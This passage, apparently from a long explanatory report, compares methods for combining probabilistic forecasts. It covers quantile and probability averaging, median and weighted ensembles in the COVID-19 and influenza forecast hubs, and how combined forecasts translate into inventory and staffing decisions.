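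Evidence from other fields is mixed. *CALQA* (2026), a paper on checking the coverage of combined forecasts, reports that averaged interval endpoints from the M4 competition were mostly too wide. But in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, the 90 forecasts of losses on bad days were not extreme enough, and probability averaging was one of only three methods that passed all four calibration tests for all six share indices.

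### Cooke's expert panels

The strongest evidence against quantile averaging comes from Cooke, who studied 49 panels of experts convened since 2006 on subjects such as ice sheets, invasive carp and oil prices. Besides the unknown quantities the panels were there to estimate, the 530 experts gave ranges for 580 quantities in their fields whose true values the organisers knew, so Cooke could test whether the true values fell inside the ranges about as often as they should. He compared quantile averaging, probability averaging, and a probability average that gave more weight to experts who had done well on the known quantities.

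| Method | Panels where the test rejected accuracy at the 5% level | Panels where it did so at the 0.1% level | Average informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | 28 | 15 | 1.03 |
| Probability averaging | 2 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Probability averaging with performance weights | 3 | 1 | 1.01 |

Informativeness measures how concentrated a distribution is compared with a vague background distribution, so it is a form of sharpness. Quantile averaging produced distributions that were about twice as informative as those from plain probability averaging, but they were often wrong.

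Most of the experts were overconfident. The test rejected 390 of the 530 experts individually at the 5% level. Averaging their quantiles can still give a good median, but the range around it is only as wide as the experts' average range. Suppose one expert gives a 90% range of 80 to 100 and another gives 200 to 220. Quantile averaging produces a range of 140 to 160, which both experts considered very unlikely. Probability averaging produces a range from a little above 80 to a little below 220.

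Quantile averaging did not always do badly when the experts were far apart. In a panel on oil, the six experts' ranges often did not overlap, and the test's p-value was about 2 in 10 billion for the quantile average, against 0.88 for the probability average. Ranges also did not overlap in a panel on IQ and earnings, but there the p-values were 0.45 for the quantile average and 0.70 for the probability average. The two panels differed in where the true values fell relative to the experts' ranges. Cooke found that neither the number of experts nor the number of questions did much to predict how badly quantile averaging would perform.

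The test detects distributions that are too narrow more easily than ones that are too wide. A typical panel had about ten test questions. If an expert's 90% ranges are exactly right, all ten answers fall inside them 35% of the time, so ten out of ten is little evidence that the ranges are too wide. Ranges that miss five of the ten answers clearly fail. Probability averages could therefore be much too wide and still pass. Cooke also multiplied statistical accuracy by informativeness to get a combined score. The two equal-weighted methods had similar average scores, 0.15 for probability averaging and 0.14 for quantile averaging, but probability averaging scored higher in about two thirds of the panels. The performance-weighted average scored best in 40 of the 49 panels, although its weights came from the same questions that Cooke used to score it.

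Cooke's panels also show a weakness of quantile averaging unrelated to width. The median of a quantile average is the plain mean of the experts' medians, so one expert's extreme median can shift it by any amount. The geometric mean of its relative error was 0.63, compared with 0.43 for the median of the probability average.

He does recommend quantile averaging for interpolation. Suppose experts have given distributions for the width of a pollution plume 10 km and 20 km downwind, and someone needs a distribution for 15 km. Uncertainty normally grows with distance, but probability averaging can give a wider distribution at 15 km than at 20 km. The 10 km and 20 km distributions differ because they describe different places, not because the experts disagree.

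### Why do the models disagree?

For planners who have no record to test against, Howerton and colleagues derive a rule from the assumptions described in the first section. Planners should average the models' quantiles if the models are noisy estimates of one distribution, and their probabilities if the models are rival hypotheses, one of which may be right.

Models A and B show what each mistake costs when shortage costs 9 and surplus costs 1:

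| How demand behaves | Expected cost with quantile averaging, 112.8 | Expected cost with probability averaging, 118.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| As model A or model B forecasts, with equal chances | 26.7 | 24.0 |

Averaging probabilities when the models are noisy estimates raises the cost by 13%, and averaging quantiles when the models are rival hypotheses raises it by 11%. Both increases get larger as the models get further apart. If their means were 70 and 130, either mistake would more than double the cost.

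The street festival is a case of rival hypotheses. Suppose one model assumes that it will go ahead and forecasts demand of 480, the other assumes that the city will cancel it and forecasts 100, and both have a standard deviation of 10. Quantile averaging gives an order of about 303, which is far too much without a festival and far too little with one. Probability averaging gives 488, because it gives the festival a 50% chance and running short is expensive. The weights in a probability average can represent the chance that each model's assumption is right, so if the planner thinks the festival has only a 5% chance of going ahead, the 0.9 quantile falls to 116.

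Howerton and colleagues tested the rule by simulating an outbreak among 1,000 people. Four models assumed different transmission rates, and two of them also assumed that immunity wanes, so that people can catch the disease again. Without waning, the models forecast up to 1,000 cases over the year. With waning, the outbreak could either die out after a similar number of cases or continue to between 1,500 and 2,000. The quantile average had a hump of probability between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, a range that neither assumption predicts. The probability average had a better CRPS for 84% of the simulated outcomes.

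Waning immunity hardly affected the peak number of weekly cases, because the peak comes before immunity has time to wane. The models differed mainly in their transmission rates. Quantile averaging did better for 54% of outcomes, and for 71% when the true rate was the average of the models' rates. These results illustrate the reasoning more than they test it, because the simulated outcomes came from the same kind of model and stayed within the range of the models' assumptions.

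The rule is hard to apply when one pool contains both kinds of disagreement, as pools usually do. Howerton and colleagues suggest that models may fall into groups that share an assumption. A planner could then average quantiles within each group and probabilities between groups. With seven demand models, for example, the planner would average the quantiles of the models that assume a festival, do the same for those that do not, and then average the probabilities of the two results.

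The same rule applies to biased models. According to Wang and colleagues, Busetti found in 2017 that quantile averaging beat probability averaging when the individual distributions had large biases. If one model is consistently too high and another too low, averaging their quantiles cancels the biases, while averaging their probabilities keeps both.

### The median gives one answer

The planner doesn't have to choose between quantiles and probabilities when taking the median of an odd number of models. Hora, Fransen and colleagues (2013), in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, showed that, under certain conditions, taking the median of the models' probabilities at each value of demand gives the same result as taking the median of their quantiles at each level.

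For seven models with smoothly rising cumulative curves, taking the median of the quantiles gives the same curve as taking the median of the probabilities. For any value $x$ and level $\alpha$, the median probability at $x$ is at least $\alpha$ exactly when at least four models give a probability of at least $\alpha$ that demand is at or below $x$. A model does that exactly when its own $\alpha$-quantile is at or below $x$. So the median probability at $x$ is at least $\alpha$ exactly when at least four of the $\alpha$-quantiles are at or below $x$, which is the same as their median being at or below $x$.

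In the first section's table, models A, B and C had 0.9 quantiles of 106, 110 and 150, with a median of 110. The probability that demand is at most 110 is above 90% under model A, exactly 90% under model B and below 90% under model C, so the median probability is also 90%.

The two methods can differ when the number of models is even. With only models A and B, the median is the same as the mean, so combining quantiles again gives 112.8 and combining probabilities gives 118.5.

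Using the median leaves open whether disagreement between the models should widen the forecast. If three models have means of 90, 100 and 110 and the same standard deviation of 10, their cumulative curves never cross, and the median is the middle model's distribution. It would be the same if the outer two had means of 50 and 150, so here the median discards the disagreement just as quantile averaging does. According to Hora and colleagues, the median is better calibrated than the probability average when the experts are independent and well calibrated. Taylor and Meng add that the median is still somewhat too wide.

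### Angular combining

Taylor and Meng suggest angular combining, a compromise between the two averages. On a plot of each model's cumulative probability against demand, probability averaging takes a vertical line, at a fixed demand, and averages the probabilities at which it crosses the curves. Quantile averaging takes a horizontal line, at a fixed probability, and averages the demands at which it crosses them. Angular combining uses parallel lines that slope downwards to the right. For each line, it averages both coordinates of the points where the line crosses the curves. The averaged points form the combined cumulative curve.

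For example, one such line crosses model A's curve at a demand of 110.5 and a probability of 0.98, and model B's curve at a demand of 119.2 and a probability of 0.82. These two points average to a demand of about 114.8 and a probability of 0.90, so the combined 0.9 quantile at this slope is about 114.8, between the 112.8 of quantile averaging and the 118.5 of probability averaging. A steeper line would bring it closer to 118.5.

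The combined distribution has the same mean at every angle, so changing the angle changes only its spread and shape. Its variance is always lower than that of the probability average. If the models' distributions have the same symmetric, single-peaked shape and the same scale, the variance rises steadily with the angle. The planner can then use past data to choose the angle:

- If quantile averages have been too narrow and probability averages too wide, some angle in between gives the right variance.
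- If both have been too wide, quantile averaging is the best of these options, and if both have been too narrow, probability averaging is.

Taylor and Meng tested the method on the American and European surveys of economists up to 2023 and on four years of hourly electricity prices from the Nord Pool market. They chose the angle from past CRPS. The table shows how much better or worse each method's CRPS was than that of probability averaging, with positive numbers meaning better:

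| Forecasts | Quantile averaging | Angular averaging |
|---|---|---|
| US growth | −0.2% | 0.6% |
| US inflation | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Euro-area growth | −1.3% | 0.0% |
| Euro-area inflation | −1.6% | 0.0% |
| Euro-area unemployment | −2.9% | −0.9% |
| Electricity prices, three models | −1.4% | 0.6% |

The gains from a well-chosen angle are small. With electricity prices, weighting the three models by past accuracy improved probability averaging by 3.9%, more than six times as much as the angle did. In the table, quantile averaging beat probability averaging only for American inflation, which weakens the earlier case for it. On weekly COVID-19 deaths, angular averaging was slightly better than probability averaging overall.

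The best angle can differ between parts of the distribution. In *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, Yu, Taylor and Meng let the angle of the lines change gradually from the lower tail to the upper. Their method can give a sharper distribution than quantile averaging, which would suit calibrated models, or a wider one than probability averaging, which would suit very overconfident models. They also point out that the effect of a fixed angle depends on the scale of the horizontal axis, which Taylor and Meng set from the lowest to the highest forecast, so a single outlying forecast changes that effect. Yu and colleagues instead measure angles relative to the quantiles of the probability average.

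### When only medians or intervals are available

Sometimes experts report only a median or a range, and the planner has no record showing how their information overlaps. Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, look for the rule that combines such reports into a single forecast with the best worst-case performance. They assume that the outcome lies within known limits and that the experts report truthfully. They measure a rule by its regret, which is how much its expected squared error exceeds that of someone who knows everything the experts know.

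Without further assumptions, no rule beats ignoring the experts and forecasting the middle of the range. Suppose two experts each see one fair coin, and the outcome is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. One coin alone gives no information about the outcome, so the experts' reports never change, but the two coins together determine the outcome. Song and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that an extra expert's information does not become more valuable when more is already known, a condition called weak substitutes.

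For $n$ experts who report medians, the best rule under this condition is

$$\text{forecast}=\text{middle of the range}+\frac{1}{n}\,(\text{average median}-\text{middle of the range}).$$

This pulls the forecast far from the reports. If demand must lie between 0 and 600, and the planner's six sound forecasts, which average 100.2, are treated as reported medians, the rule forecasts 267. It is so cautious because experts with very different beliefs can report the same median. If demand can only be 0 or 600, an expert who sees a 49% chance of 600 and one who sees no chance of it both report a median of 0. The rule's advantage over always forecasting the middle of the range is also small in a large pool. With seven experts, its worst-case regret is only 2% lower, while that of a plain average of the medians is 71% higher.

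For reported intervals, the best rule similarly shrinks the average midpoint towards the middle of the range. With $n$ experts, it improves on the constant forecast only if the intervals' coverage is below $1/\sqrt{n}$. For seven experts, this limit is 38%, so the common 80% interval is too wide to help in the worst case. The best coverage is then about 20%, roughly the interval from the 40th to the 60th percentile.

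Song and colleagues have not tested these rules on data. Their guarantee covers a single forecast judged by squared error, not a stock level judged by unequal costs of error. A planner who needs the 0.9 quantile still has to ask the experts for it.

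## What happened when epidemic forecasters replaced the mean with the median?

In July 2020, the U.S. COVID-19 Forecast Hub stopped averaging its teams' quantile forecasts and began taking their median at each quantile level. The two methods scored about the same in most weeks, but the mean was badly wrong in a few, so the median scored better overall. However, the median's forecasts ran lower, which made its forecasts of cases worse.

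The Hub had collected forecasts of weekly deaths since April 2020, and it added cases that July. Every Monday it combined the teams' forecasts for one to four weeks ahead, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the result in its official forecasts. Teams supplied seven quantiles for each case forecast and 23 for each death forecast.

The Hub accepted a forecast only if it had every quantile for all four weeks, with no negative numbers and no quantile out of order. A forecast could pass these checks and still make no sense. Ray and colleagues show teams forecasting almost no cases near the peak of a wave, and a forecast of deaths in Florida that was too high throughout. After the spike in Ohio's data in February 2021, two teams' distributions for the state were so wide that Ray and colleagues had to cut off the curves to plot them.

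### The weighted interval score

Epidemic forecasters usually judge quantile forecasts by the weighted interval score (WIS), which is twice the pinball loss, averaged over the quantile levels:

$$\text{WIS}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}2\,L_{\alpha_k}(q_k,y)$$

Here $q_k$ is the forecast quantile at level $\alpha_k$, $K$ is the number of levels and $y$ is the outcome. A lower WIS is better. As $K$ grows, the WIS approaches the CRPS.

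At levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the first section's three models gave combined forecasts of 92, 101 and 122 by the mean and 92, 101 and 110 by the median. If the outcome is 105, the pinball losses are 1.3, 2.0 and 1.7 for the mean and 1.3, 2.0 and 0.5 for the median, so the WIS is 3.3 for the mean and 2.5 for the median. If the outcome is 130, the mean's higher upper quantile gives it the better WIS, 17.0 against 24.2 for the median.

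Not every team forecasts every state in every week, so Ray and colleagues compare models by relative WIS, which sets each model against the others on the forecasts they have in common. They scale it so that a simple baseline, which repeats last week's count with a range around it, scores 1. A model that scores below 1 beats the baseline.

### Mean against median

Ray and colleagues developed their methods between late July 2020 and the end of April 2021. On 3 May 2021 they fixed a short list of methods, which they then scored on every forecast up to 14 March 2022. The second phase is stronger evidence because nobody could adjust a method after seeing its results. In both phases they fitted the methods only to the data available on the day of each forecast. This matters because health agencies revise their counts, and a revision can change which models seem to have done well.

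The median had both a better average WIS and a better worst case than the mean in most combinations of phase and target, often by a large margin. The mean's serious failures generally came when a team issued an extreme forecast, as in Ohio. Ray and colleagues repeated the comparison without the 531 forecasts, out of 19,256, affected by faulty or heavily revised data. The ranking of the methods did not change, so odd data cannot fully explain the median's lead.

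The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub made the same change a year later. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* reports that the hub collected forecasts from 48 models for 32 countries and combined them by the mean until 26 July 2021 and by the median after that. Ray and colleagues also ran their fixed methods on the European forecasts. For deaths, the mean's average WIS was about 666 deaths higher than the median's. This gap almost certainly comes from a few very bad forecasts rather than a small disadvantage every week.

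Because of the switch, the European record mixes mean and median ensembles, so *The influence of ensemble size and composition* recomputes the ensemble with the median for every date. A British project that collected forecasts from people instead of models also moved from the mean to the median, citing the hubs' experience. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* reports that the team also deleted obvious mistakes, such as forecasts of zero everywhere, before taking the median.

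The mean worked well, however, in the forecasting course that *Learning to forecast* describes. Seventeen students in Karlsruhe forecast a German share index, and the temperature and wind speed in Berlin, over 14 weeks. The mean of their quantile forecasts did about as well as the best students, although some students did poorly, and the median gave similar results. Even the weak forecasts were probably not wildly wrong, because most of them started from the same weather model and a misjudged temperature for the next day is only a few degrees out.

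### When the few high forecasts are right

Ray and colleagues checked calibration by counting how often the outcome fell at or below each forecast quantile. At most levels this happened less often for the median ensemble than for the mean ensemble, because the median ensemble's quantiles were generally lower. Forecasts of cases were already too low, so using the median made their calibration worse. Forecasts of deaths were better centred but too narrow, and neither method was consistently better calibrated for them.

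The shift probably reflects skew in the forecasts. An epidemic can double in size in a couple of weeks, but counts cannot fall below zero, so the extreme forecasts are mostly high and pull the mean up. These high forecasts are sometimes right. At the start of each new wave of cases, at most two models forecast the growth accurately.

Suppose that a state had 1,000 cases last week and that nine models forecast

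900, 950, 1,000, 1,000, 1,050, 1,100, 1,200, 1,800 and 2,400

for a week soon after. The median is 1,050 and the mean is 1,267. If a wave is starting and cases reach 2,000, the median misses by 950 and the mean by 733. If cases stay at 1,000, the median misses by 50 and the mean by 267. By absolute error, the median is the better choice unless the wave is more likely than not. By squared error, the mean becomes the better choice once the chance of a wave passes 16%. The WIS charges in proportion to the error, as absolute error does, so it is more lenient towards a method that misses the occasional wave.

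Ray and colleagues explain why it would have been hard for the Hub to delete suspicious forecasts and average the rest instead. In Florida and Texas, some models forecast exponential growth that never came. These forecasts looked much like the few that correctly anticipated the Omicron wave in January 2022, so a screen that removed them would have removed the correct ones too.

Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*, found the same drawback in the places with the most deaths. They combined forecasts of cumulative deaths that 36 teams made between late April and early August 2020. They scored 95% intervals by their width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside the interval, and whole distributions by the sum of the pinball losses. The table shows each method's improvement over the mean, with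 negative numbers for methods that did worse. The trimmed mean drops the highest and the lowest fifth of the forecasts for each end of the interval.

| Series, by total deaths | Median, 95% interval | Trimmed mean, 95% interval | Median, whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 (22 states) | 51.6% | 45.8% | 27.2% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 (25 states) | 39.9% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| Over 10,000 (4 states and the whole country) | −14.5% | −8.1% | −6.8% |

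In the last group, every leading method's upper quantiles were too low, and the median's low forecasts made this problem worse. The best 95% intervals there came from a method that widens the interval by dropping the lowest fifth of the upper limits and the highest fifth of the lower limits. It beat the mean by 6.3%. But the last group has only five series, one of which is a total that includes the other four, and the study covers 16 weekly rounds. The evidence for the median's advantage in the other 47 series is much stronger.

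### Weights that arrive too late

Some of the Hub's teams were better than others, so Ray and colleagues also tested weights. Each week they computed every model's relative WIS, $r_m$, over the last 12 weeks, kept the ten best models and gave each of them the weight

$$w_m=\frac{e^{-\theta r_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta r_j}}.$$

Each week they chose the $\theta$ that would have given the ensemble the best WIS over the same 12 weeks. At $\theta=0$ all ten models have equal weight. A model with a relative WIS of 0.8 gets 2.7 times the weight of a model with 1.0 at $\theta=5$, and 55 times at $\theta=20$. They then took a weighted mean or a weighted median of the quantile forecasts.

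In the development phase, the weights improved both the mean and the median. In the second phase, they improved forecasts of deaths but worsened forecasts of cases. For cases, the average WIS was about 2,005 higher for the weighted mean than for the equally weighted median, and about 2,387 higher for the weighted median.

Deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so a model can use recent cases to predict when the trend in deaths will turn. A few models did this consistently well, and an ensemble that gave them more weight beat the equally weighted median in nearly every week. Forecasters of cases had no comparable early signal, and the best model changed from wave to wave. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model to forecast the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It kept forecasting growth as the wave began to recede, and a few weeks later it had the worst score.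 Another model, JHUAPL-Bucky, forecast the rise of the Omicron wave in January 2022 but then predicted too many cases near the peak.

The weights followed the models' scores with a delay, so these models gained influence just as they began to fail. Ray and colleagues identified 159 local peaks in states' weekly cases and examined the forecasts made the week before each. The weighted methods were more accurate than the equally weighted median for the peak week, but much too high for the weeks after it. Ray and colleagues also calculated the best weights for each week in hindsight. These had little connection with the previous week's best weights, so no method that relies on recent scores could have done well.

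Using separate weights for each quantile level worsened the average WIS and narrowed the forecast distributions. Using separate weights for each horizon gave small gains one and two weeks ahead and small losses at three and four weeks.

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* records that the Hub had produced a weighted ensemble alongside its official one since February 2021. In November 2021, the Hub made the weighted median its official forecast for deaths. In January 2022, Ray and colleagues tested limits on the weight of any one model. A limit of 0.1, which gives ten models equal weight, did not help for cases or deaths. For cases, the WIS was best with limits near 0.2 or 0.3, and most of the gain came near the peaks of waves. For deaths, limits of about 0.3 or more made little difference. The Hub adopted 0.3. This test used past forecasts, so it is weaker evidence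 than the test of May 2021 to March 2022, but a limit of 0.3 does ensure that no model can set the weighted median alone.

In Europe, the weighted methods did worse than the equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. Ray and colleagues suspect that missing forecasts were the reason. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so many countries had forecasts from only a few of the ten chosen models, and the method rescaled those models' weights to sum to 1. If three models remain, with equal weights, two bad forecasts are enough to make the median bad. The equally weighted median used every model that covered the country.

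### Influenza since 2021

In FluSight, CDC's similar challenge for influenza, about 30 teams forecast weekly hospital admissions for each state and the whole country. Its official ensemble is the equally weighted median. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) recomputed three seasons of the ensemble using the COVID-19 Hub's weighting method and its limit of 0.3, with weights trained on the last two, four or six weeks. The table gives each weighted ensemble's WIS divided by that of the equally weighted median, so the weighted ensemble did better where the number is below 1.

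| Ensemble and training window | US, 2022–23 | US, 2023–24 | US, 2024–25 | States, 2022–23 | States, 2023–24 | States, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Weighted median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Weighted median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Weighted mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
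| Weighted mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Weighted mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

Weighted combinations beat the equally weighted median in 23 of the 36 comparisons, but none did so in all six columns. The weighted mean with a two-week window came closest. It won in five columns, but in the sixth its WIS was 2.3 times as high as the median's.

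All three weighted means did worse than the baseline, which scored 1.43, on the national forecasts for 2022–23. Their absolute errors were only about 40% higher than the median's that season, so most of the loss in accuracy was in the outer quantiles. One heavily weighted model with an extremely wide distribution would produce this pattern. With a weight of 0.3, such a model shifts a weighted mean a lot but has little effect on a weighted median.

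The weights did improve calibration at the state level. The equally weighted median's 95% intervals contained the outcome 81% of the time in 2022–23, 92% in 2023–24 and 91% in 2024–25, and every weighted ensemble came closer to 95% in all three seasons. Frutos and colleagues still suggest keeping the equally weighted median until one weighting method proves consistently better. That seems reasonable, since a forecaster in October cannot know which method will perform best that season.

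Some individual models have beaten the median ensemble. The ensemble ranked second in accuracy in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*. In 2023–24, it beat all 28 models in CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* except UMass-flusion, from the University of Massachusetts. In 2024–25, its average WIS was 140.8, according to the *season summary 2025* by Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University. The best model, PSI-PROF, scored 128.6, or 9% lower, and Delphi's own entry scored 139.7.

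A model's success in one season does not reliably predict its success in the next. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that InfluPaint, which adapts the diffusion method behind many image generators, ranked 24th of 27 models by average WIS in 2023–24 and first of 36 in 2024–25. By relative WIS, it ranked 11th in the second season. That ranking leaves out the FluSight ensembles, so it does not show whether InfluPaint beat the median. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* covers ten seasons up to 2024–25 and finds that no type of model was consistently best, but CDC's ensemble was among the top performers every year.

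Prediction markets, where people bet on the number of admissions, became a new alternative to the FluSight ensemble in January 2026. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) found that the ensemble beat the market on every scoring rule in the 2025–26 season. The best blend of ensemble and market gave the market no weight under two of the rules. Under the CRPS, it gave the market 18% of the weight, for a negligible gain.

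The ensemble still does badly when admissions change quickly. In 2023–24, its 50% intervals missed both the rise in November and the decline in January. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), which combined 37 forecasts from 29 groups, reports that accuracy fell again during rapid changes in winter 2025–26. The median of 37 forecasts shows a rise only if at least 19 of them do, so it misses a turn that only a few models predict.

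## What does combining forecasts do to inventory costs?

Combining forecasts tends to change inventory costs by a few percent, and sometimes raises them. In two studies of Walmart sales and Royal Air Force spare parts, inventory costs with combined forecasts ranged from 6% lower to 18% higher than with the cheapest single method, which nobody could have picked with certainty beforehand. How the planner turns a forecast into an order can matter as much, and that step must account for delivery time and for products that sell only occasionally.

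### From a forecast to an order

The planner in the earlier sections ordered for tomorrow, but most orders have a longer lead time, which is the wait between placing an order and receiving it. A planner who orders once a week needs enough stock to cover demand during the lead time and the week after it, because the next order won't arrive until the end of that week. The stock target is therefore the forecast of total demand over that period plus the safety stock, a buffer against forecast errors.

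Barrow and Kourentzes (2016), in *Distributions of forecasting errors of forecast combinations*, give the textbook formula for the buffer:

$$\text{safety stock}=k\,\sigma_L$$

Here $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation of the forecast error over $L$ weeks, and $k$ is the standard normal quantile at the target service level, for example 1.28 at 90%. If the planner sets the service level equal to the critical fractile and the errors are normal, this is the newsvendor rule applied to several weeks at once.

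A common shortcut takes the standard deviation of the one-week error, $\sigma_1$, and multiplies it by $\sqrt{L}$. This assumes that errors in different weeks are unrelated, but a product that suddenly becomes popular will exceed its forecast in all of the coming weeks. Trapero, Cardós and Kourentzes (2018), in *Quantile forecast optimal combination to enhance safety stock estimation*, give the formula for demand whose level drifts in this way:

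$$\sigma_L=\sigma_1\sqrt{L}\,\sqrt{1+a(L-1)+\tfrac{1}{6}a^2(L-1)(2L-1)}$$

Here $a$ is the share of each week's surprise that carries over into later weeks. With $a=0.3$, the last factor is 1.32 over three weeks and 1.66 over five. A planner who uses the shortcut to aim for a 90% service level over five weeks would reach only about 78%.

The planner can avoid both formulas by recording the difference between total demand and the forecast total for each past lead time, then taking the quantile of those errors. The same method gave the buffer of 8 units from eleven past days, but here it is applied to a longer period.

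### Why quantiles do not add

Suppose the forecast is 100 units for each of three weeks, and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 10. The 0.9 quantile of each week's demand is 112.8, and the three quantiles add up to 338.4. But total demand has a standard deviation of 17.3, so its 0.9 quantile is only 322.2. A stock of 338 would cover the three weeks 98.7% of the time instead of the intended 90%, because demand is rarely high in all three weeks. Adding the weekly quantiles would be right only if the three errors were perfectly correlated.

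The same problem arises with separate stores or products. Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, take two stores with independent, skewed demands that average 40 and 60 units. The stores' 0.95 quantiles add up to 154.9, while the 0.95 quantile of their total is 140.7. For normal errors, the excess at level $\alpha$ is

$$z_\alpha\,(\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_n-\sigma_{\text{total}}),$$

where $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ are now the standard deviations for the separate items and $z_\alpha$ is the standard normal quantile. This gap can be very large. Hu and Kang forecast Australian tourism for 76 regions over 28 quarters and compared two ways of getting the national 95th percentile, before and after adding up the regions. The two typically differed by 1.6 times the width of the 90% prediction interval.

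Summed quantiles can also be too low. Suppose that each of two air bases needs a spare part in 4% of months, independently of the other. The 0.95 quantile of monthly demand is zero parts at each base, so the sum is zero. But at least one base needs the part in 7.8% of months, so the 0.95 quantile of their total demand is one part.

Unlike means, medians of daily demand do not always add up to the median for a longer period. A product that sells on 40% of days has a median daily demand of zero, yet it sells at least once in 78% of three-day periods if the days are independent. A planner who minimises the absolute error of daily forecasts for such a product would stock none of it.

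A pool of forecasts has a similar problem. Suppose three models forecast 100 and 130, 110 and 100, and 120 and 110 for the next two weeks. The median is 110 in each week, which gives a two-week total of 220. The models' own two-week totals are 230, 210 and 230, with a median of 230. The planner needs a forecast of the total, so it makes more sense to add up each model's forecasts before combining the models.

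### The VN2 competition

The VN2 Inventory Planning Challenge scored entrants on the cost of their orders instead of the accuracy of their forecasts. It covered 599 store-product pairs from a grocery retailer. Entrants placed one order per pair each week for six weeks, and each order arrived after a two-week lead time, so an order at the end of week $t$ was first available in week $t+3$. Each unit of lost sales cost 1.0, and each unit left on the shelf at the end of a week cost 0.2. Leftover stock did not spoil. The critical fractile is 1.0/(1.0 + 0.2) = 0.833.

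Szabłowski (2026), in *One Global Model, Many Behaviors*, describes the winning entry. It forecast demand one, two and three weeks ahead with boosted decision trees trained on all 599 series together. Suppose a store has 12 units left, with 8 due next week and 5 the week after, and the three forecasts are 10, 9 and 16. Szabłowski's rule projects a stock of 12 + 8 − 10 = 10 after the first week and 10 + 5 − 9 = 6 after the second. It then sets a target for the third week:

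$$\text{target}=\hat{D}+0.967\,\varphi\sqrt{\hat{D}}$$

Here $\hat{D}$ is the third week's forecast, 0.967 is the standard normal quantile at 0.833, and $\varphi$ sets how variable demand is. With $\varphi=1$, which would suit demand whose variance equals its mean, the target is 16 + 0.967 × 4 = 19.9. The store already expects to have 6 units, so it orders 14.

The square root makes the buffer larger relative to the forecast for slow sellers. With $\varphi=1$, the buffer is 1.9 units for a forecast of 4 units, or 48% of the forecast, and 9.7 units for a forecast of 100, or 10%.

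The rule uses a critical fractile for a single period although leftover stock carries over, and it projects the first two weeks as if their forecasts were certain. To compensate for these simplifications, Szabłowski chose the $\varphi$ that gave the lowest total cost on past weeks. Because $\varphi$ multiplies the safety factor, only their product affects the orders. In effect, past costs determined the buffer, and the critical fractile only gave it a starting point. If he had used a safety factor of 1.28 instead of 0.967, the tuning would have made $\varphi$ about a quarter smaller, and the orders would have been the same.

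The entry's total cost was €3,763, 13.2% below the organisers' benchmark of €4,334. The benchmark forecast demand with a 13-week moving average, adjusted for the season, and ordered enough to cover four weeks. The entry differed from the benchmark in both its forecasts and its ordering rule, so this comparison does not separate their effects on cost.

VN2 is good evidence for adding a cost-based margin to a good forecast, but not for taking a quantile across models. Szabłowski used a single family of models rather than a pool, and took the 0.833 quantile of its forecast errors.

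About 10.6% of the weekly records came from weeks when the product was out of stock, so they showed zero sales regardless of demand. Szabłowski treated these records as missing. Pooling forecasts would not have removed this error, because models that all learned from the raw sales would tend to forecast too little.

### Amazon's delivery stations

The same approach works for capacity that cannot be stored. Casadei, Grupp and colleagues (2025), in *Node-Level Financial Optimization in Demand Forecasting*, adjust Amazon's one-week-ahead forecasts of parcel volume at each of its European delivery stations. A forecast that is too low leads to overtime, late parcels or payments to other carriers, while one that is too high leads to idle staff and cancelled routes.

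The relative costs of overstaffing and understaffing differ from station to station. Stations in Germany near the Swiss border pay higher wages, which makes overstaffing more expensive. In Mallorca, wages rise in the tourist season. Casadei and colleagues therefore estimate both costs per parcel from each station's records, giving recent weeks more weight. If forecasting one parcel too many costs twice as much as forecasting one too few, the critical fractile is 1/3. With normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1,000 parcels, the forecast then moves down by 431 parcels. The method corrects later shifts for any bias in the original forecasts and any error in the estimated costs.

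In a backtest on the records for 2024, the method would have saved $5.1 million, about a fifth of the $25.7 million that perfect forecasts would have saved. A version without the weighting of recent weeks or the cleaning of the cost data would have saved $4.7 million, so most of the gain came from the shift. A pilot in Italy was due to start in January 2025.

On average, only about 40% of the shift moved a forecast towards the actual volume. The rest made the forecast less accurate, but the errors the shift avoided cost more than the errors it added. A team that judged these forecasts by absolute error might have rejected the method.

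The rule assumes a straight-line cost curve, which is not quite accurate because stations can offer voluntary time off, so volume up to 5% below the forecast costs them nothing. Allowing for this would probably lead to somewhat higher forecasts. The method starts from one forecast per station and, like the VN2 winner, does not combine models.

### What combining does to the buffer

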